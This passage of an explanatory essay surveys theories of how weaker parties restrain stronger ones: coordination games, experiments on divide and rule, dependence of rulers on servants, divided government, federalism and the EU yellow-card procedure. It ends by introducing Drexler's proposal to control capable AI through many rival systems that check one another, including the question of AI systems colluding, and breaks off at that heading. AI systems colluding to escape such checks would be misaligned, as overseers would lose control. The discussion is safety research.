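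They take many of their examples from eastern Europe after communism. Romanian liberals saw "Europe" as the source of the political and economic institutions their country should adopt, while nationalists saw it as a threat to Romania's independence. If a government had copied European laws, liberals would have thought it was doing its duty and nationalists would have thought it was betraying the country, so the two sides could hardly have agreed on whether to resist it.

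Calvert and Johnson think that people deal with new cases by arguing, for example, that a new act resembles one everybody already condemns. This lets a constitution cover situations its drafters never imagined. But a clever ruler can exploit this by choosing acts that resemble both permitted and forbidden ones. Those who gain from such an act will find it easy to believe that it was legal.

### Paying one group to stay out

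Even when everybody agrees that the sovereign has broken the rule, B may prefer to keep its share. Weingast answers that B will think of the future, but Cason and Mui point out that the sovereign can too. If B stands up for A, the sovereign can punish B by making it the next victim and offering A the bribe instead. B then has to hope that A will stand up for it in turn, and may decide not to take the risk even if it hates what is happening to A.

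They tested this with students at two universities, in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions gave the choices neutral labels and avoided words like "leader" and "victim". In some sessions the computer formed new groups every round. In others the same three people stayed together for fifty rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half the conditions the responders could privately tell each other what they planned to do before deciding. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the leader took from at least one responder, leaving out the first twenty rounds of each session.

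| Who played together | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Same group for fifty rounds | 67.4 | 44.3 |
| Same group for eight rounds | 79.8 | 60.1 |
| Same group until the die ended it | 87.9 | 53.2 |

Repetition without messages helped much less than one would expect from Weingast's equilibrium, and the reduction in the last row was not statistically significant. Messages helped in every condition, and helped most when combined with repetition. But leaders still took from somebody in at least 44 per cent of rounds in every condition.

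The leaders did punish those who helped the victim. In the eight-round games where exploitation became the norm, nine leaders faced a first-round challenge from the favoured responder alone, and eight of them made that responder the next victim. In another version, the researchers reshuffled the responders' labels every round so the leader could not tell who had resisted. Favoured responders then challenged in about 30 per cent of cases, up from 13, and successful joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent.

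The favoured responder's promise made the biggest difference. The two responders successfully resisted divide and rule in 48 to 70 per cent of cases when both had said they would, but in at most 4 per cent when the favoured one had not. The promises were not binding, and a purely selfish favoured responder would have had no reason to keep one. Cason and Mui explain the effect by supposing that some people dislike exploitation enough to pay to stop it, and that messages help victims find out whether they are dealing with such a person.

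The leader could not see these messages. Cason and Mui argue that rulers have good reason to watch what their subjects tell one another, and they cite a Chinese rule that made people register under their real names before posting on microblogs. Everybody can learn from a constitution which acts to resist, but B also has to let A know that it will resist, preferably without the sovereign finding out.

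Students playing for small sums are in a very different position from the subjects of a state. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, addressed part of this concern by having groups make every decision instead of individuals. Groups in the leader role divided and ruled as often as individual leaders had, and groups in the responder role resisted as often as individual responders had. The experiments still leave out the risk of prison or death, which would probably make people more reluctant to be the first to resist.

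### Getting from one equilibrium to the other

Weingast's game explains how a limit can last once people expect one another to defend it, but not how they could come to expect this in the first place. Fearon's model has the same gap. In the model's basic form, a society where nobody ever protests is always in equilibrium, because a single protester would end up worse off and change nothing.

Hadfield and Weingast say that they do not yet know how to build a legal order where none exists, and that two decades of attempts in poorer countries have largely failed. Peter Ordeshook, another political scientist, sees constitutions as a way to select one of several equilibria, but concedes that the principles for designing them may still be largely undiscovered.

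The historical record suggests that good equilibria are hard to reach or easy to lose. In *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, Mittal and Weingast report research finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. These figures do not refute the theory, because it allows for both failure and success. But this is also a weakness, since anyone can say afterwards that a constitution survived because people were ready to defend it. To predict which constitutions will survive, one would have to measure beforehand what people expect of each other, which they may have reasons to hide.

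History suggests that expectations may change during crises. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) notes that constitutions often come out of crises, and the Glorious Revolution is one of its main examples. The game suggests why. While the sovereign takes only from A, B has something to lose by resisting. Once the sovereign takes from both, each group needs only a one-in-six chance of the other's help to make a challenge worthwhile. James II gave the Whigs and Tories such an opportunity by attacking both parties.

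The weak cannot count on a ruler to make the mistake of taking from all of them at once, or to repeat it. In Cason and Mui's experiments, nearly half of all attempts to take from both responders came in the first ten rounds, and the responders defeated 69 per cent of those early attempts. After that, leaders targeted one responder at a time in over 95 per cent of their violations.

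## The view that the strong are held by those they need

In Weingast's game, the sovereign takes wealth from the citizens just by deciding to. A real ruler needs people to assess the tax, people to collect it, and armed people to back up the collectors. These people are usually subjects too, and most are no stronger than their neighbours. If a ruler's strength consists mainly of their service, they can limit him by withholding it, perhaps without fighting him.

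This argument relies on the strong agent's need for the weak. In the earlier table, no coalition could beat an agent of strength 9, but all of that strength was the agent's own. Suppose instead that 7 of those 9 points came from people who served the agent. If they all stopped, the agent would have a strength of 2, the same as each weak agent.

### Borrowed eyes and hands

Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, made this argument around 1550 in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He asked why a million people put up with a single tyrant, who is often neither strong nor brave. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must be lending him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie concluded that they can bring him down by refusing to serve, without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, comparing the tyrant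 to a huge statue that falls when its pedestal is removed.

La Boétie thought that people therefore only had to wish for freedom to have it. That may be true of all the subjects together, but not of one acting alone. If a single tax collector resigns, he loses his salary and the ruler hires another. If a single soldier refuses an order, he has to answer to officers who still follow their own orders.

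La Boétie himself explained why people go on serving. One reason is habit, since people born under a tyrant take their condition for granted. Another, which he called the secret of domination, is that many people profit from the tyranny. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred. Almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free. The tyrant uses some of his subjects to control the others, and those whose service he needs most have the least reason to withdraw it.

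Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that "Force is always on the side of the governed", so those who govern have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about whether the government benefits them and who has a right to power and property. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion".

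Hume did not think fear could replace opinion. One man can hurt only the few people within his reach. Everybody else fears him because they believe others will carry out his orders, so he must already have authority over somebody for some reason other than fear.

Opinion can also limit rulers in unexpected ways. Hume noted elsewhere that the sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes, whereas a French king could tax as he pleased but it was dangerous for him to attack individuals' lives and fortunes. Weingast's theory could explain the difference, because people in the two countries may have learned to expect resistance to different acts.

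### A leader and his captains

Hume's mamluks must have had some reason to think serving the sultan was worthwhile. La Boétie doubted that a tyrant's favourites ever had a good reason to serve him, and compared them to animals whose tracks lead into a lion's den but not out. Nero, for example, had his mother killed even though she had made him emperor.

Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) models this worry with an island whose ruler collects a steady revenue. Occasionally a challenger arrives, and the ruler must defeat him in battle or lose the island. Both sides need captains, who bring troops and expect a share of the revenue afterwards. But the winner would rather keep the money, and no higher authority can make him pay, so captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

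The model uses the following quantities. The values belong to a small example with fewer captains than Myerson's own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | the leader's captains | 10 |
| *m* | his rival's captains | 10 |
| *s* | how much a larger force improves the chance of winning | 1.5 |
| *c* | what a battle costs each captain | 1 |
| λ | expected number of challengers per year | 0.2 |
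| δ | yearly rate at which people discount future income | 0.05 |
| *R* | the island's yearly revenue | 13 |

The leader's chance of winning a battle is

*p* = *n*<sup>*s*</sup> / (*n*<sup>*s*</sup> + *m*<sup>*s*</sup>).

Two equal forces each have an even chance of winning. When *s* is 1.5, a leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins about 74 per cent of the time.

A captain fights only if the expected reward covers the cost. Suppose he earns *y* a year after a victory. That income is worth *y*/(δ + λ) to him until the next challenger arrives, because he discounts later payments and expects a new battle at rate λ. If his pay is just high enough to make fighting worthwhile, he expects to break even in the next battle as well, so he can ignore everything after it. He receives the income only if his side wins, so he needs *p* × *y*/(δ + λ) to be at least *c*. The smallest yearly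 pay that will persuade him is therefore

*y* = *c*(δ + λ)/*p*.

In the example this is 1 × 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 a year. Ten captains cost 5 and leave the leader with 8.

A leader's position is worth what he keeps each year divided by δ + λ(1 − *p*). The second term is the yearly rate at which challengers overthrow him, so a leader who is likely to lose his battles values the same income less. He can pay everyone, cheat a few captains, or keep the whole revenue.

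| What happens | Leader keeps per year | Chance of winning the next battle | Value of his position |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays all ten | 8 | 50% | 53.3 |
| He cheats two and the other eight stay | 9 | 42% | 54.0 |
| He cheats and all ten leave | 13 | 0% | 52.0 |

Suppose first that each captain deals with the leader alone and cannot find out how he treats the others. If the leader stops paying two of them, those two will not fight for him again. The other eight don't know that their side has become weaker, so they go on serving for 0.5. The leader gains slightly, from 53.3 to 54.0, so he cheats.

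The captains can work this out before they join. They might offer to serve as a force of eight from the start, but each would then want about 0.6 a year, because a smaller force wins less often. If the leader paid that, his position would be worth about 49, and he would do better to pay nobody and keep all the revenue until the next challenger came. With these numbers, no force of any size can trust him against a rival with ten captains, so he gets no supporters and has no chance of winning the island.

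Now suppose the captains meet regularly and tell each other how he has treated them. If he cheats one of them, they all learn of it and stop supporting him, so he can no longer get 54.0 by cheating two. He can get 53.3 by paying everyone or 52.0 by paying no one, so he pays everyone.

The leader gains from this too. With ten captains who trust him, he has an even chance of winning a position worth 53.3, so his expected gain before the battle is about 26.7. Without the captains, it is zero. A leader who understands this will want his supporters to talk to one another, since it lets him make promises they can believe.

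### Why the captains act together

In Weingast's game, group B had to give up wealth to defend A. Myerson's captains can punish the leader more easily, by staying at home. A captain who expects the others to desert would be foolish to fight, so this punishment is less prone to free-riding than one that requires a sacrifice. The captains also have a reason not to complain falsely, because a captain who is still receiving his pay would lose it if the others abandoned the leader.

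However, a leader's supporters need to expect the same thing of one another. In Myerson's example, where rivals have thirty captains, nobody would join a leader with fewer than about six, even if he promised them all the revenue, because they would almost certainly lose. Supporting a leader is therefore another coordination problem. He has power as long as his supporters expect each other to stay, and a complaint that they all hear can end his power.

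Myerson calls their meeting place a court, in the sense of a king's court. He distinguishes a weak court, which can only refuse to help when the next challenger comes, from a strong one, which can bring the leader down at once. The weak court was barely enough in the small example. In his larger example, the revenue is 90 and a battle costs each captain 5. Competition leads each side to recruit thirty captains at 2.5 a year, which uses up 75 of the 90. A leader's position is worth 100 if he pays them, but it would be worth 360 if he could keep all the revenue until the next challenger arrived. The threat of future desertion would not stop him from doing so, and therefore only leaders whose supporters can remove them can recruit anybody.

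Myerson thinks many real institutions began this way. He traces the growth of English common law around 1160 to Henry II's need to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. He also cites evidence that Louis XIV, supposedly an absolute monarch, had to respect aristocratic rights and courtly privileges. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because Myerson did not look for cases where rulers cheated their supporters and survived.

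Myerson does discuss two tyrants, Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who terrorised their own courtiers. A ruler can do this by spreading enough suspicion to keep courtiers from acting together, which leaves them like the captains who cannot talk to one another. According to the model, such a man should never have found supporters, so Myerson treats these tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. That may be right, but it leaves a serious weakness. Supporters can bind a leader while he is still competing for power, but he may then use the power they give him to stop them from talking to one another.

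### What mass campaigns reveal about dependence

If rulers depend on other people's service, they should be most likely to fall when those people withdraw it. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) examines evidence on this from 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Almost all aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth classed each campaign as mainly nonviolent or violent. They counted it as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result.

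By this measure 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. The difference remained among campaigns that the regime had met with violence.

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their comparison probably leaves out many nonviolent failures, because historians are more likely to record a protest movement that grew large than one the police crushed in its first week. They asked experts to suggest missing cases, but this helps only with failures that somebody remembers. The list of violent campaigns also has gaps, since much of it came from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and nobody knows how far the two omissions cancel out.

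The figures on soldiers and police matter more for the argument about dependence. Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, such defections multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46. That estimate comes from only 94 campaigns and is probably imprecise, but the effect is strongly in the direction La Boétie and Hume would expect. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators, and the government fell.

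Some of the causation may run the other way, because soldiers have good reason to desert a ruler who is already losing. The data contain one observation per campaign, taken at its peak, so they cannot show whether soldiers deserted before or after the ruler began to lose.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on the chance of defection, though they had also expected soldiers to defect more readily to unarmed crowds than to rebels shooting at them. They suggest their measure was too narrow because it left out civil servants and other civilians. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections in the security forces, so people other than soldiers may have withdrawn something the regime needed.

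East Timor is instructive because its occupier needed little from the people it ruled. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, along with nearly a third of the population. The Timorese could hardly have troubled Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, by refusing to serve him, but his government relied on foreign aid and on the obedience of Indonesians. From 1988 the Timorese resistance therefore turned to public protest aimed at both sources of support. When Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession in 1991, a British filmmaker recorded it, and the United States Congress voted the following year to cut military training for Indonesia. Timorese activists also worked with Suharto's opponents inside Indonesia. After he fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

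The Timorese had found a way to use Indonesia's dependence on others. They also needed outside help to the end. After the vote, militias backed by Indonesia devastated the country, and an Australian-led force had to intervene.

### Why campaigns now succeed less often

Rulers have become harder to bring down in this way. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found long-run success rates close to the earlier ones, at 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. But the nonviolent rate had fallen from a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s to under 34 per cent since 2010, while the violent rate since 2010 was 8 per cent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, counts only mass movements demanding democracy and estimates that about 90 per cent of them have been defeated since 2010.

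One explanation is that governments have learned to recognise peaceful mass movements as a threat. They now infiltrate and divide these movements, and provoke their members into violence that will justify a crackdown. Some scholars also blame the United States' weaker commitment to promoting democracy, but Chenoweth doubts that foreign governments ever had that much influence.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. More than half of recent nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Organisers also rely heavily on social media, which helps them gather a crowd at short notice but leaves little organisation behind. The police can also read what they post.

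Movements now rely too much on demonstrations, and this is the change that matters most for the argument about dependence. A demonstration shows a ruler how many people oppose him, but he can often wait until the crowd goes home. A general strike deprives him of labor he needs. In South Africa, black workers' strikes and boycotts, together with foreign sanctions, hurt white business owners enough that many of them came to support the movement against apartheid.

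These explanations are hard to separate. People may stay away from protests because governments have become better at frightening them, and some of the violent fringes may be the work of infiltrators. Weaknesses in nonviolent movements also cannot explain why violent campaigns succeed less often than they used to, though that decline began in the 1970s. Chenoweth calls the decline puzzling and is still working on a book about it.

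A newer study suggests that the period of success was unusual. Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația*, a Romanian news report, summarises work by Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and two colleagues on autocracies from 1900 to 2019. They found that mass mobilisation made democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and about 2011. Before that period, it helped to bring rulers down, but democracies did not regularly replace them. From about 2011 until 2019, it was no longer associated even with the fall of regimes.

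### Those whom nobody needs

Even when dependence works well, it protects only the people the ruler depends on. Myerson's island has peasants as well as captains, and the peasants supply the revenue. When two peasants reach the same ripe field, both lose if they fight. If the ruler awards the field to one, the other does best to give way, because he expects the first to insist. The ruler can settle such disputes without sending a soldier and charge the winner up to the value of the harvest.

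The peasants obey him because each expects the others to obey, so La Boétie would be right that they could all stop. But they have no court in which to agree to stop. The ruler's promises to his captains do nothing for the peasants, and he may tax them heavily to keep those promises. Myerson points out that a leader can also cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust.

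The captains may prefer to keep their number small. If they share the revenue equally instead of serving one leader for the lowest acceptable pay, every newcomer takes a full share. In Myerson's larger example, the number of captains on each side then falls from thirty to eighteen.

The people a ruler needs can also take his place. Digi24 gives the example of Ethiopia, where mass protests and strikes helped overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 and a military dictatorship followed. An army that can bring down a ruler by refusing to serve him is also well placed to take power itself.

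But protection can spread to more people. Myerson suggests that if a leader has always promised to obey a constitution, his supporters may regard a breach of it as if he had cheated one of them, and abandon him. Rulers may also come to need more people. From ancient Greece to modern Europe, states that had to raise larger armies often gave political rights to the men they wanted as soldiers.

Needing people's work can constrain the strong, just as needing them to fight can. *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) models a society whose elite can punish ordinary people for not working hard enough but is itself exempt from punishment. The elite may gain by giving up this exemption. Its members then have to work harder, which makes cooperating with them more valuable, so ordinary people also work harder to keep that cooperation. One of the paper's examples is Japan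 after 1868, where reformers introduced elements of legal equality to strengthen the country, despite little pressure from below.

An elite has less reason to make this bargain when it needs less effort from other people, as it might in a state that lives on oil revenue or can automate most of its work. Myerson's captains lose leverage in a similar way when challengers become rare. If their only threat is to refuse to fight in the next battle, and the leader does not expect one for many years, he risks little by cheating them.

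## The view that government should be divided

A ruler who needs nobody's help can still be limited if he holds only part of the power. But splitting up a strong agent helps the weak only if the parts do not collude, so anyone who divides a government must also give its parts a reason to oppose one another. James Madison suggested a way to do this in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed Constitution of the United States.

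### Madison's argument

Madison thought that written boundaries between the branches of government would not hold by themselves, so the branches would have to keep one another within them. He also thought that any government of people over people must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. Weingast has since described the difficulty as a dilemma, because a government strong enough to protect people's rights is also strong enough to take them away, while a weaker one cannot protect people from their neighbours.

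Madison thinks the main control on government is its dependence on the people, but that experience has shown the need for further precautions. He starts with making the branches independent of each other. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. He makes an exception for choosing judges, because the work requires special qualifications and because judges with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

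Independence allows a branch to resist the others, but its officeholders also need legal powers and personal motives to do so. A president who can veto laws has the power to resist Congress. He also has a motive if his standing depends on the powers of his office, because he would lose standing if Congress took them over. This is what Madison meant by "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The arrangement can work even if none of the officeholders is public-spirited.

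In a republic, however, the legislature tends to dominate the other branches. Madison wanted to weaken it by dividing it into two chambers elected by different methods, and to strengthen the president. He had doubts about an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He suggested that a link between the president and the weaker chamber might protect the president better.

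The American system also divides power between the national government and the states, so that each level can check the other. But a majority of the people may still oppress a minority. A hereditary king could restrain that majority, but he might instead join it or turn against everyone. Madison preferred a large country with so many interests and religious sects that a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose.

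A constitution can create separate appointments, secure pay, vetoes and two levels of government. It can affect the variety of interests in society mainly by bringing more people under one government. The rest of the argument depends on officeholders caring about the powers of their own office. If they care more about a goal they share with the other branches, they may never use the powers that Madison gave them.

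### What holds a federation together

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast examine the division between a central government and its regions. The centre may overreach and take the regions' money and authority. The regions may shirk, each leaving the others to pay for common needs such as defence. A stronger centre can stop the shirking, but it can also overreach more easily.

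A 1997 draft of their paper develops the argument in stages. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose each region can pay 100 a year towards defence, every 100 paid produces benefits worth 120, and all the regions share these equally. Each region values next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's. If everybody stops paying once anybody shirks, six regions can cooperate without a centre. A region that always pays gains 20 a year, which is worth 100 in total after discounting. A region that shirks gets one year's share of the benefits from the other five's payments, also worth 100, and nothing afterwards. With seven regions, that share is worth about 103, so a region gains more by shirking and cooperation collapses.

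The thirteen American states had similar trouble under the Articles of Confederation, their constitution from 1781 to 1789. Congress could ask them for money but could not make them pay, and many refused.

A central government can fine regions that shirk. If it catches half of them, any fine above 200 makes paying the better choice. Suppose it also organises defence more efficiently, so that every 100 it spends on a region is worth 200 to that region. The government might still keep the money for itself, so the regions threaten to leave if it spends less on them than agreed. The table shows what happens under different agreements.

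| Centre spends per region, out of 100 | Region gains each year | Centre keeps each year | Value to the centre of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −10 | 55 | 275 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| 85 | 70 | 15 | 75 |

If the centre breaks the agreement, it can keep the whole 100 once, and then the regions leave. It will therefore honour an agreement to spend 80, but not one to spend 85. The regions would rather leave than accept less than 50. An agreement to spend anything from 50 to 80 can therefore last, and the regions all prefer 80. To hold the centre to an agreement, they need to know beforehand what counts as a breach. A constitution can define this, as in Weingast's game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens.

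In this example, a region can leave for free, but a centre with an army can make leaving costly. If leaving costs a region 150, the region will stay even if the centre spends only 35 on it. It then loses 30 a year, which is worth 150 in total, the same as the cost of leaving. The army that protects the regions also weakens their threat to leave. De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that regions should strengthen the centre only as long as the extra benefits outweigh this loss of bargaining power. If the centre designs the federation instead, it will make leaving as costly as it can without putting the regions off joining.

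Two of their cases suggest how much it matters whether regions act together. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. No other state followed, and President Andrew Jackson defeated the attempt. In China, after the government suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take back control of provincial finances. The governor of Guangdong refused, and so many other governors supported him that Li gave way.

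De Figueiredo and Weingast don't regard their cases as conclusive, and the Chinese provinces' success was brief. In 1994, a tax reform raised the central government's share of revenue from about 22 to about 56 per cent.

### Rival leaders and overlapping authorities

Regions can also restrain a national leader by producing people who could replace him. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), Myerson contrasts how autocracies and successful democracies connect local and national politics. Autocrats typically give local power to people who have served them, so local leaders depend on the ruler. In successful democracies, national leaders need the approval of local groups, and a local leader who governs well can become a serious candidate for national office.

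A governor who could challenge the president is useful even before an election. An ambitious governor gains by doing better than the president, and voters can compare what the two have done. Voters also risk less by replacing the president, because they have already seen how the governor behaves with some power.

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom went further and questioned whether authority needs to form a neat hierarchy. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they have many formally independent centres of decision-making. A city, a school district and a water authority may all serve the same street. People dissatisfied with one authority may be able to turn to another, or move to a place with a better one.

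Many reformers thought this arrangement wasteful and wanted to merge the authorities. In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared three small communities near Indianapolis that had their own police with three similar neighbourhoods that relied on the much larger city force. People in the small communities generally reported better service. This is evidence that small authorities can do their job well, but it has little bearing on whether they can restrain a national government.

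### A test in the European Union

Since 2009, national parliaments in the European Union have been able to object jointly to draft laws from the European Commission, the EU's executive. They can object if they think a draft breaks the principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU should act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

Goldoni (2014), in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*, explains the rules. Each country has two votes, and if its parliament has two chambers, each chamber casts one. Parliaments have eight weeks to object. If a third of the votes are against the draft, the Commission receives a "yellow card" and has to review the draft, though it may leave the text unchanged if it explains why. If more than half are against, the card is orange. If the Commission keeps the draft anyway, either the European Parliament or the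 Council, where the national governments sit, can stop it by agreeing with the objection.

The first yellow card came in May 2012. In 2007 and 2008 the EU's Court of Justice had restricted the right to strike where it conflicted with companies' freedom to operate across borders. The Commission responded with a draft law called Monti II, which declared that neither had priority over the other. Many national parliaments feared that the draft would disrupt their labour law. Several also argued that the EU treaties excluded the right to strike from the EU's powers.

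According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013), twelve chambers objected in time. Together they had 19 votes, one more than the 18 they needed. Seven of the twelve had two votes each, so the attempt would have failed if any one of them had stayed out. Denmark's parliament had urged others to join, and the parliaments' representatives in Brussels had kept one another informed. The Czech Senate also objected, but missed the deadline.

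The Commission withdrew the draft in September because, it said, the European Parliament and the Council were unlikely to pass it. It insisted that the draft did not violate subsidiarity. The EPP Group (2012), the centre-right group in the European Parliament, said the decision showed the growing role of national parliaments. The Greens/EFA group hoped the Commission had realised it had taken the wrong approach.

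These explanations are partly compatible. The draft needed the consent of every government in the Council, and governments usually depend on a majority in their national parliament. Objections from parliaments in twelve countries were therefore good evidence that at least one government would block it. The yellow card may have worked like Fearon's elections, by revealing opposition that already existed.

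The later yellow cards fit this interpretation. In 2013 national parliaments objected to a plan for a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept the plan, and willing countries eventually went ahead without the others, as the treaties allowed. A third card, in 2016, concerned workers whose employers send them abroad temporarily. The Commission kept that draft too, and an amended version became law without needing unanimity. In all three cases, the outcome depended on whether a single government could veto the draft. Three cases are too few to show that the cards themselves made no difference.

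Scholars also disagree about whether the parliaments used the procedure properly in 2012. According to Goldoni, the legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat hold that the draft did not violate subsidiarity and that the parliaments should not have objected to its content or legal basis. Goldoni replies that elected politicians have little reason to spend time on such a narrow legal check, and that they may reasonably use the procedure to defend what matters most in their national constitutions. If he is right, the parliaments still lack an agreed definition of the violation they are supposed to resist, which makes it harder for them to act together.

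They now object less often. The table combines figures from the European Commission's report on 2012, EU Monitor for 2021, the Commission's *Annual report 2022 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2023) and the parliaments' shared database, IPEX, for 2025.

| Year | Formal objections to drafts | Most objections to any one draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 70 | 12 |
| 2021 | 16 | 3 |
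| 2022 | 32 | 5 |
| 2025 | 18 | 2 |

Parliaments are still interested in EU laws. The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* reports that they sent the Commission 453 opinions of all kinds that year. They seem to prefer commenting separately to seeking enough votes for a yellow card. In late 2024 a conference of their EU committees asked for lowering the yellow card threshold, but the Commission opposed the change, as Agence Europe reported.

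### Comparisons between countries

Economists have also studied the effects of decentralisation across many countries, with mixed results. One theory is that local governments have to keep taxes low because people and businesses can move away. In *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), Wallace Oates tested this by comparing 43 countries and, separately, 48 American states. He found no strong relationship between the centralisation of public finances and the size of the public sector.

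Studies disagree about whether decentralization reduces corruption. Raymond Fisman and Roberta Gatti's *Decentralization and Corruption* (2002) found less corruption in countries where local governments did more of the public spending. Simon Fan, Chen Lin and Daniel Treisman's *Political Decentralization and Corruption* (2009), which used a survey of firms in 80 countries, found that firms reported more frequent and more expensive bribery in countries with more levels of government.

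Both findings could be true, since a country can let its towns spend a great deal without having many levels of government. Where there are many levels, officials at each one may demand bribes without caring how much the others have taken. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries with honest officials may be more willing to trust local governments with money. None of these studies measures whether the parts of a government stop one another from seizing power, which was Madison's main concern.

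### When one party holds every office

Madison expected officeholders to defend their offices, but many are more loyal to their party. If one party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, its members may gain more by helping one another than by guarding the boundaries between their offices. One party held all three in nine of the sixteen Congresses between 1829 and 1861, according to De Figueiredo and Weingast's list of who controlled the national government.

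Mexico is a more extreme example. It had a federal constitution with separate branches throughout the twentieth century, yet the Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, held the presidency for about seventy years. Weingast (2003) explains that the party kept the votes of people who preferred the opposition by rewarding its supporters and punishing its opponents. For example, it withheld public money from towns that voted for the opposition. If the difference in treatment was large enough, even people who disliked the PRI did better by voting for it. Because the towns depended on money from the central government, they could not check its power.

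Defenders of divided government can reply that the divisions make such control harder to keep. A party that has lost the national government can still win a region and show how it governs. Mexico's opposition began to do this in 1989, when it won its first state governorship. In 2000 Vicente Fox, a former governor of Guanajuato, defeated the PRI's candidate for president. This supports Myerson's argument about local leaders, although it also shows that a ruling party can keep such leaders out of power for decades.

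### Local rulers as masters

Limits on the central government can also protect local rulers who oppress their own people. In the United States, the doctrine of states' rights protected slavery. After South Carolina's defeat over the tariff, Jackson and his adviser Martin Van Buren built a broad agreement that the national government should do very little. De Figueiredo and Weingast credit this agreement with keeping the federation stable for a generation. It also gave Southern slaveholders what they wanted most, a national government that could not interfere with slavery, while enslaved people had no part in the agreement and could not leave.

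Myerson draws on the nineteenth-century jurist Henry Maine, who saw traditional villages as small oligarchies. Newcomers may find work there but have no claim to the land, and their descendants can become a permanent landless class. A village that fears attack has a reason to give full membership to everyone who will fight for it. If a larger state keeps the peace, the established families no longer need newcomers to fight and can keep excluding them.

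Madison foresaw part of this problem. He predicted that if Rhode Island left the union, its majority would oppress the minority so often that the people would soon want a ruler independent of them all. He proposed placing small communities within a large republic, where no one group could easily dominate and the national government could check the states. But the national government can end oppression that a state's rulers want to keep only if it can overpower them, so limits that prevent it from robbing the states can also leave it too weak to protect the people in them.

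### When nobody can act

Divided governments may also fail to do things that most people want. Suppose that a single chamber would pass 90 per cent of good laws and 50 per cent of bad ones. If three such bodies must all agree, and each judges independently, they will pass about 73 per cent of the good laws and 12.5 per cent of the bad ones. This is an improvement if bad laws do serious harm, but not if the country urgently needs the good laws it loses. If one party controls all three bodies and they always vote alike, they will pass 90 per cent of good laws and 50 per cent of bad ones, just as a single chamber would.

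Madison listed controlling the governed as a government's first task, so he would not have defended a government that could not act. The Articles of Confederation had let a single state block a national tax, and the new Constitution removed that veto. People can therefore support divided power and still argue for fewer vetoes.

A harder objection to answer is that inaction favours whoever already benefits from existing arrangements. In 1819 the House of Representatives voted to keep further slaves out of Missouri and gradually end slavery there. The Senate refused, and Missouri joined the union as a slave state two years later.

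## The view that AI should be divided among rival systems

Some researchers think that people could limit very capable AI by keeping it in many separate systems that check one another, even if people trust none of those systems. They think this because the people who build AI systems can decide much of what each system knows, remembers and tells the others. Madison could divide a government into branches, but he did not have this control over its officeholders.

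The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case for this view. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990.

### How designers could make collusion difficult

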